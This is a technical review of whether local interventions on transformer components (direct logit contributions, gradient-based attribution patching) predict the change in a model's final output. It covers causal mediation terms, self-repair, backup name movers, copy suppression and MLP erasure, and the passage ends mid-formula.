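# Do local causal interventions on transformer components predict changes in the model's output?

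## What do "local" and "global" effects mean when one part of a transformer is changed?

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models and many image-processing systems. It is a stack of layers, each containing smaller parts that a researcher can switch off or overwrite while leaving the rest of the network alone. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on these interventions. A researcher deletes a part, looks at what changes, and infers something about what the part was doing.

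The effect of changing one part of a transformer can be measured at the part itself or in the model's final output, after everything downstream has recomputed. The two measurements often differ in size and sometimes in sign, so that deleting a part that pushed towards the right answer can make that answer stronger. Whether the first measurement predicts the second is an empirical question, but the terms need defining first. Papers use "local" for at least three different measurements and disagree on which effect to call "indirect".

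### How a transformer adds up its answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Inside the model, each position in the sequence has a running vector called the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole network from the point of view of this vector. It starts as a learned embedding of the token, and each later part reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. With z for the stream, a for the output of a layer's attention block and m for the output of its MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network):

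z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Each part only adds to the residual stream, but a later part can cancel what an earlier part added by adding its negative.

An attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, multiplies the weighted sum of their stream vectors by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions. The MLP block consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron measures how strongly the stream points in a learned direction, applies a nonlinear function to that number, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result.

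After the last layer, the model normalises the stream. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size σ and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a rival answer.

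The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits would also be a sum, with one term for each head, each neuron and the original embedding, if σ didn't depend on the whole vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold σ at its value from the normal run, which makes every layer's contribution to a logit exactly linear.

So a component affects the output directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, by changing the input to every later component. Nearly all the difficulty in this subject comes from the indirect effect.

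### Ways of changing one part

McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal graph, with activations as nodes. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), cuts node Z off from its usual inputs, fixes it at the value z′, and recomputes everything after it. Unlike most researchers in medicine or economics, the researcher here knows the entire graph, down to individual parameters, and can run the same input with and without the intervention.

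The next choice is the replacement value, z′. Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) points out that if a head never outputs zero in normal use, zeroing it gives later heads a kind of input they don't normally get. How much the choice of z′ affects the sign of a result is a large empirical question.

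Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a second, deliberately chosen input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris", the component carries some information about which country the prompt names. The test can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original one, and denoising restores an original activation in a run on the altered prompt. The two are not symmetric, for reasons explained below.

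Activation patching gives one number at the end, and as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes, that number doesn't reveal whether the head acted on the logits itself or worked through some other component downstream. Path patching separates the two by changing a connection instead of a whole node. The version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence, takes four runs:

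1. Run the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Do the same for the new prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output taken from the new one, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value, and read off the logits.

If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result approximately measures the head's direct effect. The procedure freezes the other attention heads but not the MLPs, so an effect that passes through a later MLP still counts as direct. McGrath and colleagues freeze all other components, including MLPs.

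### Direct, indirect and total effect

The framework comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, the intermediate variable, which has its own effect on the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with attention heads and neurons as the intermediate variables.

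Their running example is the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of this effect passes through a given neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes under "man". They call the resulting change in the ratio the natural indirect effect. The natural direct effect is the change in the ratio when the prompt switches to "man" but the neuron keeps its value from "nurse".

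McGrath and colleagues use the same words one level down. For them the treatment is the change to the component itself, from z to z′, and the intermediate variables are all the other activations, M. Let Y be the output, m the normal values of M, and m̃ the values M takes once the component has changed. Writing Y(z, m) for the output with both fixed:

Total effect: TE = Y(z′, m̃) − Y(z, m)

Direct effect: DE = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

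Indirect effect: IE = Y(z, m̃) − Y(z, m)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of changing a component. The direct effect is the part that reaches the model's output only along the residual stream, with all other components' outputs fixed at their original values. The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when the component keeps its original value but everything else takes the value it would have if the component had changed.

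Papers can use different names for the same effect, which can confuse readers who compare them. When one head is overwritten and the later layers recompute, Vig and colleagues call the result an indirect effect (of the prompt, through the head), while McGrath and colleagues call it a total effect (of the head). The second usage better suits the question of local and global effects, since the direct effect is then the local measurement and the total effect is the global one.

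A component can have a large total effect on the output and no direct effect. Only components at the final token position directly affect the next-token logits, because information at other positions can reach the final position only through attention heads. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

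### Why the pieces need not add up

It would be convenient if direct plus indirect always made total. The definitions above don't guarantee it. Subtract DE and IE from TE, and what is left over is

Y(z′, m̃) − Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m̃) + Y(z, m)

which is zero when the output is a plain sum of what the component contributes and what everything else contributes. For logits with σ held fixed, it is such a sum, and the pieces do add up. Let σ move, or measure probabilities instead of logits, and a remainder appears.

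When the treatment is a change of prompt, as in Vig and colleagues' work, the remainder can arise in many more places, because the chosen head and everything that bypasses it both feed into later nonlinear layers. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s − 1), where s is the sum of its inputs, and the prompt edit raises both the head's contribution and the contribution that bypasses the head from 0 to 1. Either change alone leaves the neuron's output at 0, but both together raise it to 1. The effect through the head and the effect around it are therefore both zero, although the total effect is 1.

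Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work this out for transformers in general. The total effect of the prompt change splits into a pure indirect effect through the component, a pure direct effect around it, and an interaction term:

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

They show that INT is the product of three things: how far the edit moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the network is in between. If the downstream computation is affine (linear plus a constant), INT is zero. They also show that denoising measures PIE while noising measures PIE + INT, which is why the two directions of patching can give different results. In the invented neuron, denoising the head gives 0 and noising it gives 1.

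The gap can be large in a real model. In the name-finishing task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, with the name that appeared once. Head L9H9, which copies the right name to the output, has a pure indirect effect of +2.575 on the margin and an interaction of −2.281. It ranks as the most important head in the model under denoising, but its effect under noising is +0.294, because removing it makes little difference when the rest of the circuit is running normally.

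Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that direct and indirect effects through attention heads came close to summing to the total effect. Additivity requires a head's effect to be the same whether the rest of the model runs on the original prompt or the edited one. When they plotted these two effects against each other, the fitted slope was 1.04, with a fair amount of scatter (R² = 0.78). Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the near-additivity to the small size of the edit, which seems right to me in substance. In their account, swapping a single pronoun changed neither the head nor the paths around it very much, so the interaction between them could not become large.

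Neurons in the same study behaved quite differently. In GPT-2 small, their separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while changing all of them at once gave an effect of 112.3. Part of that gap could come from the measure, which is a ratio of two probabilities. This ratio is the exponential of the margin between the two log probabilities, so contributions that add in the margin multiply in the ratio.

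### Three things called "local"

In the most literal sense, a local effect is measured at the component's own output slot. This matters most for models with many outputs. An object detector with a transformer decoder uses a set of vectors called object queries, each of which produces one predicted box with a label, and the queries exchange information through attention. Someone can cut the attention link between two queries and check whether the box from one of them improves, but this doesn't measure the effect on the other boxes. The title of *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) contrasts local and set-level effects, and the paper expresses the hope that more careful interpretation will curb overclaiming from ablations with positive results.

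In language models, "local" more often means the direct effect on the logits. A quick way to get it is to multiply a component's output by the unembedding matrix, a technique called direct logit attribution (or the logit lens, when applied to the whole residual stream). Sharkey and colleagues stress that this captures only the direct effect. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes the equivalent intervention, which subtracts the head's output from the stream at the very end of the model and adds the ablated output in its place. One weakness of the plain logit lens is that it ignores the final normalisation. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its logit-lens results against direct effects from path patching, which include the normalisation, and reproduced them all.

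Then there are gradient-based predictions, which are local in the calculus sense. Attribution patching takes the slope of the output with respect to a component's activation and multiplies it by the intended change:

predicted effect = (z′ − z) · ∂Y/∂z

The slope includes every downstream path, so this is an estimate of the total effect. It is local because it relies on the slope staying the same from z to z′. The approximation takes less computation than ordinary patching, which needs a fresh run for each component. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version of this approximation that scores every connection in the network with two forward passes and one backward pass. Sharkey and colleagues report that such approximations work well in practice, but that a first-order approximation is sometimes poor.

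"Global" is less ambiguous. It means the change in the model's final output after everything downstream has recomputed. For a language model, this is the total effect on the margin, and for a detector, it is the effect on the quality of the whole set of boxes. A sign reversal occurs when an intervention's local or direct effect has the opposite sign from its global effect.

### A two-component example

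An invented model with two components is enough to show when that happens. Component A writes an amount a into the margin. A later component B reads A's output and writes b = c − k·a, where c is what B would write without A, and k is how strongly B pushes back. The margin is

a + b = c + (1 − k)·a

Removing A eliminates its own term, so the direct effect is −a. B no longer offsets A and writes c, which is k·a more than before, so the indirect effect is +k·a. The total effect is −a(1 − k), which is exactly the sum of the two because everything here is linear.

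Set a = 2 and c = 1. The direct effect of removing A is −2 in every row:

| k | B writes | Margin with A | Margin without A | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |

When k is negative, B builds on A, so removing A does more damage than the direct effect suggests. McGrath and colleagues say one would naively expect this, because an ablation should also disrupt downstream components. At k = 0.7, removing A lowers the margin by 0.6 instead of 2. At k = 1.2, removing A raises the margin by 0.4, so the total effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect.

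So in the linear case, partial compensation can only shrink an effect. Reversing the effect requires k greater than 1, meaning that B removes more than A adds. Self-repair, in which later components make up for a loss, therefore doesn't imply that removing a part might help. A model that makes up 70% or even 99% of a loss still ends up with a loss. In the k = 1.2 row, the intact model performs worse with A than it would without it, even though A's own term supports the right answer.

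McGrath and colleagues measured something close to k. For each attention layer in a 32-layer model, they regressed the downstream compensation on the direct effect, and they found slopes below one at every layer past the 13th. Slopes below one correspond to shrinkage, but they were fitted over 1,209 prompts, so the compensation could still overshoot on individual prompts.

Real networks have several later components like B. If each responds to A separately, their k values add, so two components with k = 0.6 have a combined k of 1.2, which reverses the sign even though neither would do so alone.

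B's response may also be nonlinear. Suppose B writes 1 − 0.3a². At a = 2 the margin is 1.8, and removing A lowers it by 0.8, to 1. But the slope of the margin at a = 2 is −0.2, so a gradient-based estimate predicts that removing A raises the margin by 0.4. Weakening A slightly does raise the margin in this model, even though removing A entirely lowers it.

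## How well do local measurements predict the change in the output?

In the two-component example, k alone determined the gap between the direct effect and the total effect. Nobody knows k in advance for a real model, so researchers have had to test how well a local measurement that takes little compute predicts the effect of changing the component. Most of the evidence concerns two such measurements, a component's direct contribution to the logits and the gradient of the output with respect to the component's activation.

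### Direct contribution against ablation

The question dates largely from the 2023 Hydra paper by McGrath and colleagues. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers, 1,209 factual prompts that stop just before the answer, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token, they compared each attention and MLP layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred next token with the change in that logit under resample ablation, in which they replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary from both measurements so that a shift shared by all tokens wouldn't count.

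For most prompts and layers, the ablation had a smaller effect than the direct contribution, although one would expect damage downstream to make it larger. The correlation between the two was low except in the late layers.

How well a component's direct contribution predicts the change in the output depends on the component's depth. In the early layers, direct contributions are close to zero and miss nearly all of the drop in the logit. In the middle layers, they overestimate the drop because later layers restore about 70% of the lost logit. In the last few layers, they match the measured drop because almost no later computation remains to respond to the intervention.

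The compensation is surprisingly regular. After an ablation at layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the downstream response. But the direct effect multiplied by a constant can still be a poor predictor of the total effect. The total effect is what remains when two large numbers nearly cancel, and it includes all of the unexplained 8% of the variance in the downstream response. If compensation at some layer offsets 70% of the direct effect on average, with the same 92% fit, the direct effect explains about 68% of the variance in the total effect. If compensation offsets 90%, the direct effect explains only about 12%.

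Direct readings have been better at finding the right component. *Successor Heads* looks for attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The test multiplies out one short path through the model (the embedding, the first MLP, the head and the unembedding) and uses no ablation. A head passes the test for "Monday" if this path gives "Tuesday" the highest score among the days of the week. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences.

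Heads of this kind appear in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and the paper reports that they are important for low loss when the next item in a sequence is due in ordinary training text. This test is looser than the Hydra comparison. It supports using the direct reading to identify the head, but a head can matter even if later layers replace part of what it wrote.

### When most of the contributions cancel

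Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, splits models into components much smaller than layers. Each MLP neuron is one component, and so is each channel of each attention head, where a channel is one number in the head's internal output. A 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small has 46,080 such components. Each one adds a signed amount to the logit of the predicted token.

Most of the contributions to the predicted token cancel out. Across 18 models, the contributions that oppose the token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution, which is support minus opposition. If the net is 1, the opposition is 7 and the support is 8, for a total of 15 when signs are ignored.

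This matters when ranking components by absolute contribution to count how many it takes to explain a prediction. Ninety percent of the absolute total is 13.5, and nearly all of that cancels. In Oskin's main model, where the opposition is 20 times the net, it takes 23,971 components, about half the model, to reach 90% of the absolute total. Ranking by signed contribution, it takes 53 components to reach 90% of the net.

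The order of the list changes as well as its length. A ranking by absolute contribution puts the components that most lower the answer's logit next to those that most raise it, and removing a component that lowers the logit can raise it. Oskin removed the top components under three rankings and measured specificity, which is the drop in the predicted token's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits. The table's second column gives the actual drop under the signed ranking as a share of the removed components' summed contributions.

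| Components removed | Actual drop as share of summed contributions | Specificity, signed ranking | Specificity, absolute ranking | Specificity, ranking by activation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking is the most specific at every component count. Ranking by absolute contribution is the least specific at 4 and 16 components, but at 64 it is more specific than ranking by activation size.

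I would be careful with the number 53, because those components hold only about 4% of all the support for the answer. Total support in that model is about 21 times the net, and the count stops once the components' support adds up to the net. That stopping point is a choice, and it doesn't show that the other supporting components are irrelevant. The ablations are better evidence. Deleting the top contributors in order changed the prediction after a median of 13 components, whereas deleting randomly chosen components changed it at most 5% of the time.

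The signed contributions were good at identifying components that the prediction needed, but poor at predicting how much deleting them would lower the logit. The logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of the contributions, a shortfall that Oskin attributes to self-repair. The Hydra figure for middle layers implies that about 30% of the direct effect remains. The units are different (whole attention layers in one case, a handful of neurons and channels in the other), but both results are evidence against treating a direct contribution as the effect of a deletion.

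### Why a slope can mispredict an ablation

Attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of the total effect, comes from expanding the output Y around the component's normal value z:

Y(z′) = Y(z) + (z′ − z) · ∂Y/∂z + ½ (z′ − z)ᵀ H (z′ − z) + …

The estimate keeps the slope term and drops all later terms. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as z moves.

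The dropped terms can matter, for example, when attention saturates. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the attention weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their attention scores. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. A patch that moves s to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but multiplying the slope by the change in s predicts a fall of only 0.03.

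Cancellation matters more for signs. The slope had the wrong sign in the nonlinear version of the two-component example, and when two paths nearly cancel, very little curvature is enough to cause this. Suppose a component adds 1 to the margin per unit and a later one locally takes away 0.95, so the slope is +0.05. If the later one takes away an average of 1.05 over the whole step, the real effect is −0.05 per unit.

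AtP*, a 2024 refinement by Kramár and colleagues, targets both problems. When a patch changes a head's queries or keys (the vectors that determine where the head attends), AtP* recomputes the attention softmax exactly. It also repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, so that two paths whose effects cancel in the full gradient may show up separately.

The gradient can also be close to zero because of training, regardless of what the component does. Training stops near a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the average loss. Shrinking a component's output by 1% is the same as shrinking its output weights by 1%, so at an exact minimum, the average training loss has zero slope in that direction for every component. The gradient estimate of how deleting any component changes that loss is therefore zero. This doesn't apply to a margin on prompts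 that a researcher has picked, because training doesn't drive that margin's slope to zero.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets of three kinds. McCann replaced the output of each of ten components with its average, measured the change in loss, and compared it with the change estimated from the gradient. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the correlations between estimated and measured changes were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585.

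The estimates were anti-correlated with the measurements in three of the five runs, as McCann says, but each correlation is based on only ten components. With ten points, a correlation must be about 0.63 or larger in size to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the five reaches that, and barely. The average of the five is −0.07. These results are good evidence that the gradient was useless here, but weak evidence that it pointed the wrong way.

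In a smaller check on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.05 across six blocks. The predicted effects were 10 to 100 times too small, which is expected when the slope of the loss is close to zero and the intervention acts on an entire block.

### The integrated-gradients repair

McCann's remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from z to z′ instead of taking it at one end:

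predicted effect = (z′ − z) · ∫₀¹ ∂Y/∂z at the point z + t(z′ − z) dt

With 32 points along the line, the correlation rises above 0.9995 in all five bracket models and to 0.98 in Pythia-70m. It has to rise, because integrating a function's slope between two points gives the difference between its values at those points. The formula therefore equals Y(z′) − Y(z), apart from the error of using finitely many points. McCann acknowledges this and calls the resulting pass tautological.

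The repair is therefore of little use for predicting ablations, because it needs many gradient evaluations to recover a number that one ablated run would give directly. It does help diagnose the failure, since it shows that the slope at the starting point was the cause and that the code for measuring the effects was sound.

McCann also ran a version of the test that could fail. After aligning the internal coordinates of the five bracket models, he used component effects computed in one model to predict measured effects in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, which indicates some predictive value but is far below 0.9995.

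### How far the intervention moves the component

If curvature is what breaks the gradient estimate, smaller interventions should be easier to predict. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, puts a bound on this. Let ε be the size of the step and d its direction, and divide the measured response by ε so that steps of different sizes are comparable. The gap between this response and the slope is then at most

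½ L ε ‖d‖² + τ/ε + ν

where L limits how sharply the output can curve, τ is any error already present in the raw measurement, and ν is the remaining sampling noise. The first term grows with the step. The second grows as the step shrinks, because dividing by a tiny ε magnifies whatever error was there. So a researcher can't escape curvature by making the intervention as small as possible, at least when checking the slope against real runs.

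The accompanying experiment uses a small transformer trained on sequences from two independent random processes. Erramilli intervened at 32 places, one for each pairing of a layer with a token position, and changed several at once. He predicted the effect of each combination by adding up the gradient estimates. On held-out combinations, these predictions explained 94.3% of the variance in the response at a step size of 5. At a step size of 8, this fell to 81.8% because the output had begun to saturate, which made the estimates too large.

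Erramilli fixed most of the problem by multiplying all the estimates by a single number, fitted to a sample of measured responses. This raised the figure at the larger step to 96.0%, and eight measured responses were enough to reach 94.8%. I find this the most practical result among the gradient tests, because the correction needs few measurements and was tested fairly on held-out combinations. Erramilli also reports that, after the same kind of calibration, an additive prediction of refusal behaviour reached 98.3% on held-out interventions in Qwen-2.5-7B, a much larger model.

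The correction multiplies every estimate by the same positive number, so it can't fix an estimate that has the wrong sign or account for an effect that appears only when two components change together. In GPT-2 small's name-finishing task, one group of heads copies names to the output and another lowers those names' scores. Erramilli found that adding a term for the interaction between these two groups improved the held-out predictions more than adding one for either of the other two pairings he tried.

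Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured the error of the gradient estimate in a large model on realistic text. They reworded multiple-choice questions from the ReClor dataset and ran both versions through Qwen3-32B. Then they inserted the residual-stream vector from the reworded version into the run on the original, at the last prompt token and layer 54 of 64. Over 601 pairs, the insertion moved the margin by 0.90 on average. The gradient estimate was off by 0.175, about a fifth of the average effect.

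Averaging the slope along the path reduced the error to 0.130. In exact arithmetic the error should have disappeared, and doubling the number of points barely changed the result, so I suspect the remaining error comes from the low-precision number format the model ran in.

There was a larger gap between the effect of the patch and the effect of rewording the whole question, which the patch was supposed to explain. The rewording moved the margin by 1.15 on average, and the patch missed this effect by 0.39. A more accurate estimate of the patch's effect can't remove that error, because the patch changes one vector and the rewording changes the computation at many positions. A gradient can predict the effect of a patch well even when the patch only partly reproduces the effect of changing the input.

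### How much of the network comes afterwards

A gradient measured halfway through a network can predict the change in the output only if the estimate still holds after all the later layers. Hu and colleagues first tried their approach at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. They used the gradient there to estimate how much a rewording would reduce the margin, and tested whether the estimate could identify rewordings that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

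The gradient estimate had an AUROC of 0.683. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking questions by how narrow the margin was on the original wording did better, at 0.869. The gradient estimates were also too small, since they almost never predicted that the answer would flip.

The results at layer 54 were quite different. Hu and colleagues first predicted the outcome from the original margin and the size of the change in the residual stream, which scored 0.974. Adding the gradient estimate raised the score to 1.000, but the test included only 14 failures, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The two tests also used different questions, and the layer 54 test added the gradient to a fitted model instead of using it alone. The results are consistent with predictions improving near the output,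 but they don't isolate depth as the cause.

The Hydra comparison is better evidence on depth because it used the same prompts and the same two measurements at every layer. But it concerns direct contributions, which exclude the response of later layers. A gradient includes that response, so its errors should depend on how nonlinear the response is as well as how large it is. I expect a mid-layer gradient to predict well when the change is small and the part of the network it passes through is nearly linear, but the evidence reviewed here doesn't include a clean test of this.

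### Ranking effects is easier than predicting their sign

Some of the highest correlations in this literature are for predictions of only the size of the change in the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) scores a component by how strongly its output feeds into later components. For a later attention head, the score is how much the component's output spreads out the head's attention scores. For a later MLP, it is the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs. Computing both takes one ordinary forward pass and no gradients.

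To test the scores, they subtracted a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting held-out text. They did this 156 times in Pythia-6.9B. The within-layer rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.86 for subtraction from attention inputs and 0.90 for subtraction from MLP inputs. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, these averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

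These are strong results for choosing which components to study first. They are less informative about finer distinctions, because Chen and colleagues picked five components per layer to cover the range of scores, and components with very different scores are easier to order than ones that are nearly tied. The more important limitation for sign reversals is that the scores can't be negative, so a component that helps the model and one that hurts it can have the same score.

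In one case from the same paper, a large contribution was a poor guide to a component's role. When Chen and colleagues traced credit backwards through the name-finishing task, first-layer components received a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts in which no name repeats. Heads that earlier patching experiments had identified as part of the mechanism received much less credit on the controls. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a constant bias, a similarity that a large score on a single prompt would not reveal.

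Erramilli's high percentages have a related weakness. In the small transformer, four of the 32 places to intervene accounted for 98.4% of the summed squared effects. A prediction that gets those four right will explain most of the variance, even if it gets the signs of the other 28 wrong.

Hu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict the sign of the change. They studied cues in the prompt that suggest an answer, using cases where the model's written reasoning doesn't acknowledge the cue. They kept the written reasoning fixed and compared a prompt containing the cue with one that presented the cue's words as unrelated text. They then patched part of the difference between the two runs at layer 54 and measured the change in the log probability of the suggested answer. The gradient correctly predicted the sign of this change for 73 of 82 maths and health questions (89%).

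Hu and colleagues label the 89% result post hoc. They had predicted in advance that the patch would raise the probability of the suggested answer on average, and they turned to signs after that prediction failed. The meaning of the 89% also depends on how evenly the signs were split. It would be impressive with an even split, but if 70 of the 82 effects had shared a sign, always guessing that sign would have scored 85%, and the gradient would have added very little.

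Local measurements could predict the sign of most output changes and still fail in the cases that matter most here, where the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The sign is hardest to predict in these cases because a small error in either effect can reverse the prediction. These components have small total effects, so they contribute little to a correlation or a percentage of variance explained, and they may be rare in a sample of strong interventions. A fair test would select components with a large direct effect and a total effect close to zero, and score the sign predictions on those alone.

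## Which later mechanisms cancel or reverse an ablation?

Later parts of a model can compensate for an ablation through several mechanisms, most of which researchers first found in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. All of these mechanisms usually make an ablation look less harmful than its direct effect suggests. Some can also reverse the effect, and the best evidence that this happens on average comes from 2026 experiments on small Pythia models.

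### Heads that copy a name, oppose it or stand in reserve

In the name-finishing task, called indirect object identification, a typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit margin of 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three "name movers" (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

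Two other late heads, L10H7 and L11H10, called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Replacing a name mover's direct contribution with one from a sentence about three unrelated people sharply reduced the margin, while doing the same to a negative name mover raised it. Removing a head that lowers the correct answer's logit should raise the margin, so the head's direct effect correctly predicts this rise, and it isn't a sign reversal.

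Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. In the intact model, four of these "backup name movers" behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly copy the wrong name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise affected the margin, they removed the name movers again and held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, so other components must offset part of that increase. The negative heads are obvious candidates because they act against whatever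 name the model is copying.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) examined what activates the backup heads. The weights of GPT-2 small suggest that a name mover's output makes the backups attend less to the name it has copied, so ablating the name mover restores that attention. Most backups hardly responded when the researchers removed only the part of the name mover's output that raises the logit of "Mary". The backups must therefore be reacting to something else in the name movers' output, which nobody has identified.

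*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. That can't be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, propose that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it changes the residual stream in a way that leaves the others idle. When they gave the backups the residual stream from before the name movers, the backups began to copy names. The swap also removes what all the layers in between added, so this result is suggestive at best.

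### Copy suppression

L10H7 behaves the same way on ordinary web text as it does with "Mary". McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour copy suppression and illustrate it with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. L10H7 reads this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

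The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model is predicting the token, the head's attention weights favour that same token over all others.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version of the head. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers those tokens' own logits. They replaced everything else with averages, then used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution moved. It moved 23.1% as far as it did when they averaged away the head's whole direct effect, so the paper counts the remaining 76.9% as explained. That figure is a share of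 the head's effect on the output distribution, not the percentage of tokens on which the head suppresses copies.

Copy suppression makes ablations hard to interpret because it depends on an earlier component having made the prediction. If an ablation removes an overconfident copying component, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress and stops subtracting from the prediction. McDougall and colleagues tested this on the name-finishing task by giving the negative heads the name movers' output from a different sentence. This almost eliminated the negative heads' strong preference for attending to the right name over the wrong one. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after name movers were removed.

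After an ablation, a suppressor can restore only about as much as it was removing, because it can do little more than stop suppressing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) calls the amount removed in the intact model the standing suppression. To reverse an ablation on their own, the suppressors would have to remove more in the intact model than the ablated component contributes, and then restore nearly all of that amount after the ablation.

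In Pythia-410M, standing suppression amounts to about 1.1 logits, or a quarter of the margin. Gupta and colleagues estimated the effect of removing copying heads that contribute 0.5 logits to the margin in this model. Suppression weakened by about 0.37 logits, and backups and normalisation restored roughly another 0.18, so the margin ended up about 0.05 higher than in the intact model. None of these mechanisms was large enough to reverse the loss on its own.

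L10H7 lowers the model's loss on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it worsens almost as many individual predictions as it improves.

### Erasure by late MLP layers

MLP layers can work against earlier components too. In Chinchilla 7B, late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the token that the model currently prefers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the late MLPs lowered it less. They call this erasure, and they separate it from self-repair with a small invented model:

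y = x + f(x, u)

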